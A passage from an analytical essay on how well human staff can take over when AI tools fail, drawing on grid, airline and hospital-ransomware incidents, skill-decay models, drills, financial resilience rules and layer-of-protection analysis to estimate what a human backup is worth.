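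The difference could be large. In the earlier example of the hospital with a million scans, radiologists failed on 2% of ordinary scans and 40% of crisis scans, and coverage was 72.6%. Suppose reliance on AI raises their failure rate by 60%, as in the third row of the table. If the rate rises only on ordinary days, coverage barely changes, falling to 72.2%. If it rises in crises too, radiologists fail on 64% of crisis scans and coverage drops to 56.1%. A test on an ordinary day would give the same result in both cases.

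## How people have performed when automation failed

People who have kept all their skill can still fail as a backup. They must notice that the machine has failed and have enough time to act. There must also be enough of them for the workload, and they need records, controls and communications that work without the machine. If each of these five conditions, including skill, held 90% of the time and independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time. Perfect skill would raise that to 66%, so an organisation that only trains its people would still face most of the risk.

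One event can remove several of these conditions at once, and having more of one can partly make up for a lack of another. For example, a small team may manage if it has a week to do the work.

Three incidents involving older kinds of automation show how much the conditions other than skill can matter.

| | Ukraine, 2015 | Ohio, 2003 | Southwest Airlines, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the failure | Within minutes | After about 90 minutes | Over about three days |
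| Time to act | Hours | About 40 minutes | Days |
| Enough people | Yes | Unclear | Too few schedulers |
| Records, controls and communications | Switches worked by hand, but attackers disrupted phones | Data available, but alarms dead and screens slow | Crew records out of date, phone lines jammed |

### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity company saw their cursors move by themselves and start switching off substations. Attackers had broken into three regional companies. They opened the breakers, or main switches, at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). At one of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, the attack started at about 3:35 p.m. and cut off 30 substations for three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis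 of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016).

The attackers had also prepared for the human response. They disabled the devices that let operators control the breakers remotely, scheduled the backup power for phones and data centres to switch off, and wiped computers. A flood of calls blocked Kyivoblenergo's call centre for three hours. The companies took their control systems offline, sent engineers to operate the substations by hand, and restored power within six hours.

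This failure was obvious, and the equipment still worked by hand. The engineers also didn't need to know how the attackers had got in, which took about two months to establish. Blocking the call centre probably did limited harm because an engineer can close a breaker without hearing from customers. AI tools often do work that is harder to take over. One engineer can restore a substation with a few actions, but when a tool that makes thousands of judgements a day fails, trained people have to consider thousands of cases.

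Manual operation also lasted much longer than the blackout. According to Idaho National Laboratory, more than two months later the companies still could not control the breakers remotely and were running the substations by hand. A backup team with enough people for one evening may not have enough for several months.

The Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro also switched many plants to manual operation after ransomware hit its computers on 19 March 2019. It refused to pay the ransom and rebuilt its systems from backups. Its smelters kept running, but the plants that shape aluminium into parts lost much more output after several could not connect to their production systems. Workers at both kinds of plant knew their jobs, so the difference probably depended more on how much each job relied on the missing computers than on skill.

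### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost there range from $4 billion to $10 billion. It began in the area served by FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company whose operators relied on software to sound an alarm when something changed on the grid. The official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, reconstructed the afternoon:

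| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives. The alarm software stalls soon afterwards |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company phones about a line that briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy has no alarm for it |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and a backup server takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails too |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines touches a tree and disconnects |
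| 15:08 | IT staff finish restarting the main server and believe they have fixed it. The alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more major lines touch trees and disconnect |
| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells IT staff that the alarms aren't working |
| 16:06 | The loss of another line sets off the wider blackout |

This was a silent failure, because the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine. They also used their outdated information to dismiss phone warnings. More than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect the alarm software, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the organisation that set reliability rules for the grid.

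The rest of the control system was still collecting valid data. If the operators had known about the fault, they could have checked the grid by going through their screens one by one, although some screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. But FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn them that the alarms had failed. The servers automatically paged the IT staff, who did not tell the control room operators who had to take over.

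When the main server failed, the alarm program, still stalled, moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. A second AI system used as a backup could fail in the same way if it copies everything from the first, including the fault.

Operators might not have prevented the blackout even if they had known about the alarms. The Task Force thinks it may already have been too late by 15:46, about 40 minutes after the loss of the first major line. The only possible remedy by then was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. That is about a fortieth of the 61,800 megawatts in the area that eventually lost power, but it would have meant deliberately blacking out FirstEnergy's own customers. The Task Force recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation if they do this under approved guidelines. It also found that FirstEnergy had not trained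 its operators adequately for emergencies and had let trees grow too close to its lines.

An AI tool that reports only problems has the same weakness as the alarms. If an AI reader stopped marking fractures but otherwise seemed to work, the radiologists might think they were seeing a run of patients without fractures. Testing it every hour on a scan with a known fracture would reveal the fault, as long as whoever saw the result told the radiologists.

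### How Southwest Airlines lost track of its crews

In December 2022, a winter storm forced Southwest Airlines to cancel most of its flights at Denver and Chicago Midway, its two largest stations, where about a quarter of its flight crews start and finish their work. The airline's chief operating officer told a Senate committee that a weather problem on 21 December had become a crew-scheduling problem by 24 December (Watterson, 2023, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*).

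Crews usually work a three-day series of flights. If the airline cancels the first flight, the crew may be in the wrong city for the rest. Southwest's software could find replacements, but only if schedulers had entered each crew's current assignment. Late cancellations came in faster than the schedulers could update the records. Watterson said the software "didn't stop working", but it then had too little accurate information to find replacements, which left even more work for the schedulers.

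Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, told the same hearing that schedulers had to work out crews' routes with pencil and paper. The schedulers became so overwhelmed that they told the dispatchers, who manage the flights, that they could take no more enquiries. Crews who phoned in spent hours on hold. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers, and the airline flew 517 planes empty to get aircraft and crews into position.

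Southwest therefore had plenty of pilots but not enough people who could match them to planes. According to Murray, it had no schedulers in reserve. Watterson told the senators that the airline had more employees per aircraft than ever before, so total staffing is a poor guide to whether a human backup is adequate.

Southwest recovered by giving its schedulers less to do. On 26 December it decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights for the next three days, and it returned to a full schedule on 30 December with few problems. Waymo could have limited its backlog in the same way by taking cars off the road early. Southwest's disruption still led to 16,900 cancelled flights and more than two million stranded passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023). Travel Weekly's *DOT fines Southwest a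 record $140 million for operational meltdown* reports that the department also found the disruption had overwhelmed the airline's customer-service staff and automated messages.

The union and the airline disagreed about the cause. Murray blamed years of underinvestment in scheduling and pointed to a similar breakdown in October 2021, when storms in Florida led to more than 2,200 cancellations. Southwest's chief executive said the weather had started the trouble and pushed the technology past its limits. Both had an interest in their version. Neither the storm nor the software can be the whole explanation, because many other airlines recovered quickly, according to the committee's chair in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023), and Murray said some of them used the same scheduling software. Southwest's scheduling practices and its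 shortage of schedulers probably explain why it recovered more slowly.

Afterwards, Southwest began upgrading the software so that it could clear a large backlog. It also gave crews better ways to contact schedulers electronically and arranged for extra staff to help at the first sign of a backlog.

AI tools that plan deliveries, shifts or repairs can fail in the same way. After an outage, the tool's information is out of date, and people have to correct it before the tool can help them. People doing the work by hand therefore also need to record what they have done, while they are already very busy.

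### What falling back to paper costs patients

Case studies can show why a human takeover failed, but they rarely measure how much worse people do without their usual systems. Ransomware attacks on hospitals are better for measuring this because there have been enough of them for statistical analysis. Doctors and nurses can usually tell that an attack has happened, and they are as skilled as before, but they may lose access to patients' records, scans and the systems that dispense drugs.

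*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) studied attacks on American hospitals using claims data from Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Hospitals under attack often send ambulances elsewhere, so the patients they admit during an attack may differ from their usual ones. The study therefore looked at patients who were already in hospital when the attack began.

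It compares their death rate with that of patients who left the same hospitals during the five weeks before the attack. It then subtracts the corresponding difference at hospitals that were not under attack. This removes anything that affected both groups of hospitals equally, such as a bad flu season. Neprash and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different comparison group:

| Comparison hospitals | Extra deaths per 100 patients | Average death rate | Relative increase |
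|---|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state | 1.27 | 3.74% | 34% |
| Hospitals that suffered an attack at least five weeks later | 1.40 | 3.64% | 38% |

The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.4 to 2.1 extra deaths per 100 patients for the first comparison and from 0.5 to 2.3 for the second. The attacks almost certainly did harm, but the amount is uncertain.

The relative increases also look larger than they should. Patients who are in hospital on any given date tend to be sicker than the average patient, because people with minor problems don't stay long. At the comparison hospitals, the death rate among patients still in hospital was about 2.8 percentage points higher than among those who had already left. Their normal death rate was probably around 6%, so the increase was about a fifth.

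The result depends somewhat on the choice of comparison hospitals. In an earlier draft of the paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay used a broader group of hospitals in the same state and found only 0.77 extra deaths per 100 patients, which fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. In that draft they also found no increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, so some of the patients who died during the attacks might have died soon afterwards anyway.

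The number of deaths was fairly small. SecureWorld (2024), writing before the final version came out, reported an estimate of 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The draft covers 74 attacks in those years, so the estimate is less than one Medicare death per attack, although younger patients may have died too.

A staff shortage probably doesn't explain the deaths. The draft found no change in the number of clinicians at work, while hospitals treated 17% to 24% fewer patients in the first week, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Income from outpatient imaging fell by 44%, which suggests that many patients went without scans or had them elsewhere.

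Neighbouring hospitals had working computers but took in most of the patients whom the attacked hospitals could not treat. Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths among the neighbouring hospitals' existing patients. Working records and equipment seem to have mattered more than a lighter workload, although the extra patients may have been spread over enough hospitals that none came under much strain.

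An outage that affected only an AI reader should do less harm than ransomware, because radiologists would still have the scans and patients' histories. That assumes they could still read scans well without the AI. The study can't be used to calculate coverage, because it compares paper with working computers and does not show how many patients would have died if nobody had taken over.

### Why famous cases are a poor guide to how often people fail

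Investigators write long reports about disasters, but when a person successfully takes over from failed automation, the only record may be a line in a logbook. Suppose people take over successfully in 95 out of 100 automation failures. If every unsuccessful takeover gets a published report but only one in 20 successful ones does, the reports will cover five unsuccessful takeovers and about five successful ones. A reader of those reports would conclude that the human backup fails about half the time, when it actually fails 5% of the time.

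FirstEnergy is an example of the missing cases. Its staff told the Task Force that the alarm software had failed several times before, and none of those failures became well known. Operators may have noticed them and monitored the grid in other ways, which would be evidence of a good backup. It is also possible that nothing important happened on the grid while the alarms were down, in which case the operators were lucky and the earlier failures are no evidence that they could cope.

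Some unsuccessful takeovers also go unrecorded, especially when the harm is small or hard to trace. If an outage delays a few scans and one patient's treatment starts a day late, perhaps nobody will connect the two. The bias can therefore be in either direction, though it probably makes large failures look more common than they are.

The best way to reduce the bias is to list machine failures, whatever their outcome, and then find out how people did. The hospital study comes close to this, because its list of attacks draws on a commercial monitoring service and on the data breach reports that hospitals must file by law. News reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care in only 31 of the 74 attacks in the draft, so someone who collected stories of disrupted hospitals would have missed most of the other 43.

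Deaths still rose when the study counted all the attacks, so the finding of harm does not come from looking only at famous ones. Neprash and colleagues also left out the two largest attacks and found 1.15 extra deaths per 100 patients with one comparison group and 1.26 with the other, only slightly fewer than before. The 1.15 figure is weaker evidence because its margin of error includes zero. In the draft, the 31 attacks with reported disruption had a larger effect on deaths than the average attack, so a study of those alone would have overstated the usual effect.

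### When the people who did the work have left

The Ukrainian companies still had engineers to send to their substations, and the hospitals still had their doctors and nurses. An organisation that has replaced most of the people who did a job with an AI tool has a harder problem when the tool fails, even if the remaining staff are as skilled as before.

Suppose an insurer receives 2,000 claims a day. It once had 100 staff who each handled 20 a day, but now uses an AI tool and has kept only 15 of them. If the tool goes down, the 15 staff can handle 300 claims a day, or 15% of the total. A three-day outage would leave 5,100 claims waiting. If the tool could process 4,000 claims a day after it came back, it would clear this backlog in under three days while keeping up with new claims. Customers would be annoyed, but most claims can wait that long. A hospital in the same position could not leave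 85% of its emergency scans waiting for days.

If the insurer has to give up the tool for good, it must rebuild its old workforce of 100. Suppose each experienced person can train two newcomers in three months, and those newcomers can then train others. Starting with 15 people, the insurer would have 45 after three months and 135 after six. With only 5 people left, rebuilding would take nine months. With none, it would first have to find someone from outside who knew the work.

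| Experienced staff kept | Share of claims handled in an outage | Time to rebuild the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15% | 6 months |
| 5 | 5% | 9 months |
| 0 | 0% | Depends on finding outsiders |

The value of the last few experts therefore goes well beyond the claims they can handle. They are a poor backup during an outage, but they make recovery possible. Rehiring former staff would speed up recovery, unless they had found other jobs or many insurers wanted them back at the same time.

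Newcomers also need knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which repair firms inflate their bills. Frimpong notes that an organisation that withdraws an AI tool may lack confidence in human decisions. The work may also have changed, because organisations adapt their procedures and performance targets to the AI. Even an experienced person who returned to the insurer might find that the old forms and approval steps were gone.

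Records can also pass on the AI's mistakes. Frimpong points out that an AI system's classifications often go into an organisation's databases as if they were facts. If the insurer's tool had wrongly marked many honest claims as suspicious, newcomers who studied past cases could learn to make the same mistake.

These mechanisms are plausible but unmeasured. The better documented of Frimpong's two examples is a Dutch system for detecting fraud in childcare benefits, which contributed to false accusations against about 26,000 families. Official inquiries recorded harm, including unpaid compensation, that lasted long after the system was withdrawn. This is good evidence that switching off a system does not undo its effects, but it doesn't show whether the tax authority's staff had become less able to judge claims themselves.

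## Drills, required practice and rules for keeping a backup usable

A human backup costs money even in years when the AI never fails. The insurer that kept 15 of its 100 claims staff would have to keep more people available, give them tools that still work when the AI doesn't, test whether they notice a failure, and keep them in practice. Training can't give them more time, but the insurer can sometimes gain time by cutting back the service, as Southwest did when it cancelled flights.

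### Reserve staff

Rehiring the other 85 people full-time would cancel out the savings from the AI. The insurer could have spent less by moving them to other jobs in the company and having each of them work on claims one day a month. That would have taken 85 working days a month, or about four full-time salaries, and the insurer could have called on all 100 people again in an outage.

This works only if the reserve staff can be spared from their other jobs during the crisis. If a storm disables the AI tool and also causes a surge in calls to the insurer, people who moved to the call centre can't both answer phones and handle claims. The insurer should therefore draw its reserve from people whose work can wait, such as marketing staff.

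The human backup also shrinks as people retire. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that companies are likely to give AI agents the tasks that junior staff learn from. It suggests tracking juniors' progress and setting aside tasks for them slightly beyond their current ability.

### Tools that share no supplier with the AI

Reserve staff need to log in, see records and phone each other. An organisation should trace each tool they use for this to its supplier, and then to the supplier's own suppliers, because two companies may depend on the same data centre. A constantly updated second copy of the whole claims system would be expensive, but a read-only copy that another company stores each night costs much less and would let staff handle many claims with information at most a day old.

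EU law already requires something similar of central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns shares and bonds. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), they must have a second computer site far enough from the first to have "a distinct risk profile". Staff must be able to get into it immediately if they lose the first.

### Unannounced drills

An announced drill can show whether staff can do the work, but not whether they would notice a failure or answer the phone at night. Surprise drills can cause little disruption when the work can wait. If the insurer switched off its tool for half a day, 1,000 claims would arrive and the 15 staff would handle 150. The tool, which can process 4,000 claims a day, would clear the other 850 within half a day of being switched back on.

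A drill for silent failure has to include wrong answers. For example, a manager could plant 20 bad decisions among the day's claims, count how many the staff question, and correct the rest before they reach customers. The workload should also be as heavy as in a crisis, because a drill at a lower load can be falsely reassuring, as in the robotaxi example.

An emergency department can't safely switch off its AI reader as a test, but its radiologists could practice without the AI on copies of past scans while it continues to serve patients. Live tests can still be possible in high-stakes work. DORA requires the financial firms that regulators select to let testers attack their live systems at least every three years.

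### Regular work without the AI

Two drills a year may reveal a loss of skill but are too little practice to prevent it. According to *The enrichment paradox*, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low. Hospitals could similarly turn off the AI reader for routine scans on quiet mornings.

A less demanding method is for radiologists to record their own reading before they see the AI's. The patient benefits from both readings, and the radiologist learns from each disagreement. However, people may search less carefully if they know that the AI will check their work, so some practice should be fully unaided. Old scans with known diagnoses are good for this. Two hours a month would take little more than 1% of a radiologist's working time, and could include crash injuries, which radiologists rarely see on a quiet morning.

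The design of the AI tool matters too. *The enrichment paradox* cites an experiment by Bastani and others in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower on exams taken without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers showed no such decline.

### The enrichment-paradox model

*The enrichment paradox* also tries to calculate how much practice is enough. Its model has two variables, both between 0 and 1. H is human capability as a share of full skill, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. They change over time as follows:

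Change in H = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Change in D = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn at a rate set by α, but only from the tasks they still do themselves. They forget at a rate set by β, and faster the more they delegate. In the second, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own, and when others around them delegate. The constants γ and δ set the strength of these two effects.

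The simulations use 0.05 for α and 0.03 for β. At these rates, people with 80% of full skill improve if they delegate less than about a quarter of their tasks and get worse if they delegate more. As their skill falls, the AI looks better by comparison, so they delegate more and lose more skill.

The main simulations follow 100 people for 200 steps, starting at about 80% of full skill:

| AI capability (K) | Human skill at the end (H) |
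|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Skill falls most steeply when K is about 0.85, which the paper calls the critical threshold. In the equations alone, full skill remains stable until K reaches 1. Skill collapses earlier in the simulations because random variation pushes some people into a cycle of delegating more and losing skill. The paper estimates K by dividing an AI model's test scores by those of human experts. On this measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025.

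In the simulation mentioned earlier, with a K of 0.9, making the AI unavailable a quarter of the time raised final skill 2.7-fold. But real outages are far rarer. Claude's API was down about 0.5% of the time in the summer of 2026, and even a 5% failure rate raises skill in the simulation only from 0.127 to 0.16.

Required practice works in much the same way:

| Share of tasks that people must do without AI | Human skill at the end (H) |
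|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The paper's figures don't support its claim that a 20% practice requirement preserves most human capability. The requirement leaves skill 92% higher than it would be with no requirement, but at less than a third of its full level. Keeping even half would take a requirement of about 40%, or two days of every working week.

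### How well the evidence supports the model

The paper estimates the forgetting rate, β, separately for exams, colonoscopy, navigation and flying. Each estimate sets one number from one observed decline, so the model was bound to fit. For colonoscopy, the paper converts the fall in adenoma detection observed in Poland into a loss of 2% of skill a week. At that rate, doctors would lose almost two-thirds of their skill in a year, far more than any of the colonoscopy studies found.

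In the model, whether skill survives depends on how fast people forget compared with how fast they learn, but these four cases provide no evidence about learning. The paper sets α to 1 when it estimates forgetting, but to 0.05 in the simulations that produce the collapse.

Its main empirical test uses the maths scores of 15 countries in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, from 2003 to 2022. With three parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores, but much of that variation comes from lasting differences between countries such as Finland and Indonesia. The fit also has little to do with AI, because the paper uses the spread of the internet as its measure of delegation and the last of these tests took place before ChatGPT existed. Curriculum changes and the pandemic could also have lowered scores, and the paper concedes that it can't establish the cause.

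The PISA test checks only the equation for skill, because the paper uses internet data for delegation. It doesn't test the second equation, in which people delegate more as their skill falls, and the predicted collapse depends on that equation.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, show why this matters. In their separate model, if people always delegate the same share of their work, p, their skill settles at a single level:

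(1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. A tipping point appears only when people adjust their reliance on the AI according to how well it performs. This favours a fixed quota of unaided work over advice to practise more, since people who are losing skill would have more and more reason to ignore the advice. But the right quota depends on Δ, which Huang and Vishnoi do not estimate from data. With 20% unaided work, skill settles at 11% of its full level if Δ is 2, and at 71% if Δ is 0.1.

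People would also need less practice if they learned something while using AI. *The enrichment paradox* assumes that delegated tasks teach nothing, whereas *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) assumes that they teach a little.

The claim that lost skill is almost impossible to recover is the weakest part of the enrichment-paradox model. According to the paper, people with no skill would need about 2,000 steps to reach half of full skill, even if they stopped using AI. Solving the paper's equation gives about 92 steps, because learning speeds up as skill returns. For comparison, people who delegate everything take about 69 steps to fall from 80% of full skill to 10%. In this model, people stay unskilled mainly because they keep delegating.

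The paper's supplement also conflicts with its main text. For a K of 0.9 and a 5% failure rate, final skill is near 0.35 in the supplement but 0.16 in the main text.

The paper calls the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis". To test it, researchers would have to track whether skill drops abruptly as AI improves and whether it returns slowly once the AI is gone. Until then, rather than adopt the 20% figure, an organisation would do better to measure how well its own staff perform without AI and adjust their practice accordingly.

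### Rules about trust and rules about survival

An organisation may keep up its human backup only if a regulator insists. Shelby distinguishes between two kinds of regulation that apply to AI in finance. Trustworthiness rules, such as the EU AI Act, concern whether a system is safe, fair and transparent, while resilience rules concern whether a service would survive the loss of that system. A bank with an accurate, well-documented model could satisfy the trustworthiness rules and still have no rehearsed way to continue if the model's only supplier had an outage.

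Different departments usually handle the two kinds of rules, and Shelby says these departments rarely share a risk register. One team may check a tool for bias without anyone asking who would do the tool's work if it stopped.

Shelby's central claim is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". This is right for urgent work, because a written plan is no use without people available to read the scans, but it is a little too strong for work that can wait. If the insurer had kept only five experienced people and a good manual, it could still rebuild its claims team in nine months. That ability has some value, but the insurer shouldn't record it as protection against an outage next week.

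### Do any rules require work without AI?

British financial firms must set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each important service and test whether they could stay within it. *SYSC 15A.5 Scenario testing* (2022), part of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rulebook, requires these tests regularly and after any material change to the business. Under FCA guidance, firms should consider scenarios in which they lose key people, outside suppliers or technology. According to Shelby, the FCA applies its resilience rules to AI as it does to any other technology.

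However, the guidance allows for paper-based tests as well as simulations and live tests. It also lists the loss of people and the loss of suppliers as separate scenarios, with no instruction to combine them. A bank could discuss the loss of its chatbot in a meeting without finding out whether its call centre would cope.

DORA is stricter. It requires financial firms to test their continuity plans for computer systems at least once a year, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The detailed standards on EUR-Lex require these tests to challenge the plan's assumptions and check that staff can respond adequately. Firms must plan for pandemics, power cuts and a shortage of critical staff, as well as for a service whose quality falls to an unacceptable level, which could cover silent failure. But a firm that plans to switch to a second AI supplier could test the switch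 without having anyone do the work by hand.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI in many industries. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. Stopping it causes an outage, but the article doesn't require anyone to be able to take over the work. Shelby reports that an EU agreement postponed the main high-risk obligations to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products.

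The Bank of England will include advanced AI in its 2027 resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). But the article describes AI as a source of cyberattacks and disruption, not as a tool banks might have to do without.

None of these rules specifically requires a firm to test whether its staff can do an AI tool's work without it. Regulators could add a day without the AI to the yearly tests that DORA already requires.

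### When upkeep is not worth the cost

Practicing without AI can mean giving some people worse service today. In the study of US veterans, AI devices raised adenoma detection by about 5 percentage points. Suppose a clinic does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and its AI is unavailable for 10 of them. If doctors must work unaided in a tenth of the other 990, they will find adenomas in about five fewer patients than they would with AI. If this practice prevents a 6-point loss of skill, the size of the Polish decline, they will find adenomas in 0.6 more patients on average during the 10 outage examinations. The practice would then cause about eight times as many missed cases as it prevents.

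The clinic would break even if it lost the AI for about 8% of the year, or one month. An emergency withdrawal could last that long, but the clinic could also postpone many of its examinations. Urgent work cannot be postponed, and if a miss during an outage did ten times the usual harm, practice would break even once the AI was unavailable for about three days a year. The calculation is different for practice on old cases, which takes staff time but does not put patients at risk.

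People can also use the time that AI saves to become better at something else. *The enrichment paradox* tests this with a two-skill version of its model. If people put all their freed time into the second skill, their total capability rises modestly, but the gain disappears once AI can do both.

Where AI far outperforms people, even well-practised staff may be a poor substitute, and money spent on drills could do more good if spent on a second, different automated system. Hurricane forecasters who lose their best AI model are better off with a physics-based model than with more practice at forecasting by hand. People can also be too slow. The standards under DORA give central counterparties, which guarantee trades between financial firms, at most two hours to recover their critical functions, and clerks could hardly take over that volume of work in time.

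Practice is a better investment than a second machine where the work is urgent, people do it nearly as well as the AI, and the organisation could plausibly lose the tool for days or weeks. Emergency radiology may well meet all of these conditions. A second machine is better where people are much slower or less accurate, provided that it does not depend on the same suppliers as the first or tend to make the same mistakes. The organisation would still need a few experts who can tell when both machines are wrong, and it should concentrate practice on them instead of spreading it across the whole staff.

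## Estimating what a human backup is worth

The worth of a human backup is the harm an organisation should expect without it, minus the harm it should expect with it, minus the cost of upkeep:

Worth = expected harm without backup − expected harm with backup − cost of upkeep

All three amounts have to cover the same period and use the same unit, such as dollars. "Without backup" means whatever would happen if nobody stood ready, which isn't always the worst outcome. A hospital with no radiologists on call might send its patients elsewhere, causing a delay rather than a missed injury. The harm with a backup includes any harm the backup causes, for example when staff switch off a working AI tool by mistake. Upkeep includes reserve staff, drills and the worse service some customers get while staff practise.

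### From failures caught to harm removed

A test on an ordinary day measures how many ordinary failures people catch. That is the wrong figure to use if most of the harm comes from failures in crises, when people do worse. The organisation should work out the harm separately for each condition, such as ordinary days and crises, and add the results.

The earlier hospital example had a million scans, 1% of them in crises. The AI reader failed on 0.1% of ordinary scans and 20% of crisis scans, and the radiologists failed on 2% and 40%. Suppose that a failure in a crisis does 100 times the harm of an ordinary one.

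| | Ordinary | Crisis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI failures | 990 | 2,000 | 2,990 |
| Harm per failure | 1 | 100 | |
| Harm without backup | 990 | 200,000 | 200,990 |
| Radiologists fail too | 20 | 800 | 820 |
| Harm with backup | 20 | 80,000 | 80,020 |
| Harm removed | 970 | 120,000 | 120,970 |

The backup removes 120,970 of 200,990 units of harm, or 60%. It catches 73% of the failures, while someone who assumed that the AI and the radiologists fail independently would have expected 98%. Crises account for 99.5% of the harm, so the share of harm removed is almost exactly the radiologists' success rate in crises.

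If lost skill raises the radiologists' failure rate in crises from 40% to 60%, they fail on 1,200 of the AI's 2,000 crisis failures. The harm with the backup rises to 120,020 units, so the backup prevents only 40% of the harm that would occur without it.

To compare harm with upkeep, suppose that one unit of harm is worth $100 and that upkeep costs $2 million over the million scans. The backup removes $12.1 million of harm, so it is worth $10.1 million after upkeep. The loss of skill lowers that to $6.1 million. The hospital would therefore gain from extra practice that prevented the loss if the practice cost less than $4 million.

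### How much credit engineers give an operator

Engineers at chemical plants and refineries routinely quantify how far they can rely on a person. Many use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), multiplying the frequency of a dangerous event by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose a tank would overfill once in 10 years without safeguards. If an operator fails to respond to the alarm 1 time in 10, and a separate automatic shut-off fails 1 time in 100, the tank overflows about once in 10,000 years. The engineers then compare that frequency with a target.

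This calculation uses the conditional failure probability as the operator's chance of failing. If that chance is 1 in 10, coverage is 90%, which engineers call a tenfold risk reduction.

Ten is also the usual limit on the risk reduction factor a company can claim for an alarm with a human response. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the British safety regulator, allows a factor of up to ten for such an alarm as a "low integrity" safeguard. A company that claims more has to treat the whole arrangement as a safety instrumented system under the standard IEC 61511. EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm*, a definition from an association of equipment users, likewise requires a formal safety design for any claim above ten, and includes the operator's action in the failure rate. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and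 SIL Analysis*, adds that IEC 61511 allows a factor of less than ten for a plant's ordinary control system, which British industry defines to include the operators' actions.

*Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies gave alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others credited them with a hundredfold reduction. ISA (2016), the automation engineers' society, suggested that a hundredfold reduction might be the most to claim for a control system and its alarms together, because a person is part of that layer of protection.

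The claim that one alarm reduces risk a hundredfold is hard to defend, even if the operator is perfect. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* calculated that the equipment alone, from the sensor to the valve, would fail on 4.5% of occasions with ordinary hardware and 2.4% with safety-rated hardware. To achieve even a tenfold reduction overall with ordinary hardware, the operator could fail on no more than about 6% of alarms. For a human backup, the equivalent of this equipment is the logins, phones and records that people need before they can start.

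The hospital's radiologists reduce the number of failures by a factor of 3.6 and the harm by a factor of 2.5, both far short of ten. The assumption of independence would have given a factor of 42, which is high enough that any process engineer should have doubted it.

### The conditions attached to the credit

A human backup must meet certain conditions to get even the tenfold credit. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) sets out the ones that LOPA practitioners apply. An IPL is an independent protection layer, and to count as independent it can't rely on an operator to correct their own mistake, because whatever caused the mistake, such as fatigue or overwork, may still be present.

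The operator also needs enough time to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it. Bridges and colleagues usually want the time allowed for this to be at most half the time before harm occurs. It should also exceed 5 minutes for work entirely in the control room, or 10 minutes if someone has to go out into the plant. They set aside 5 minutes for the decision in a simple process and 10 in a complex one. They allow no credit under LOPA if the operator has to diagnose a novel fault.

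The company must also write a troubleshooting guide, train every operator who might be on duty (including stand-ins), and collect evidence that the operators succeed. Auditors check all this, typically after a year and then every five years.

Expert judgement is enough to support the tenfold credit only if none of these statements is true:

- The operator has less than 15 minutes.
- The operator has no explicit criteria and instructions.
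- The response involves several people.
- The operator gets no feedback on whether the action worked.

If a hospital lost its AI reader while treating casualties from a coach crash, its response would fail this screening. Several radiologists would have to share the scans, some of them urgent, and they would not learn that evening which injuries they had missed. The hospital would have to calculate or measure their failure rate.

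Chambers also writes that HSE does not accept a claim for an operator who has other demands on their time, or who relies on the same sensor and alarm display as the control system. In a crisis, nearly every human backup has other demands on their time, so a strict assessor might give many human backups for AI tools no credit for the days that matter most.

### Base error rates and time pressure

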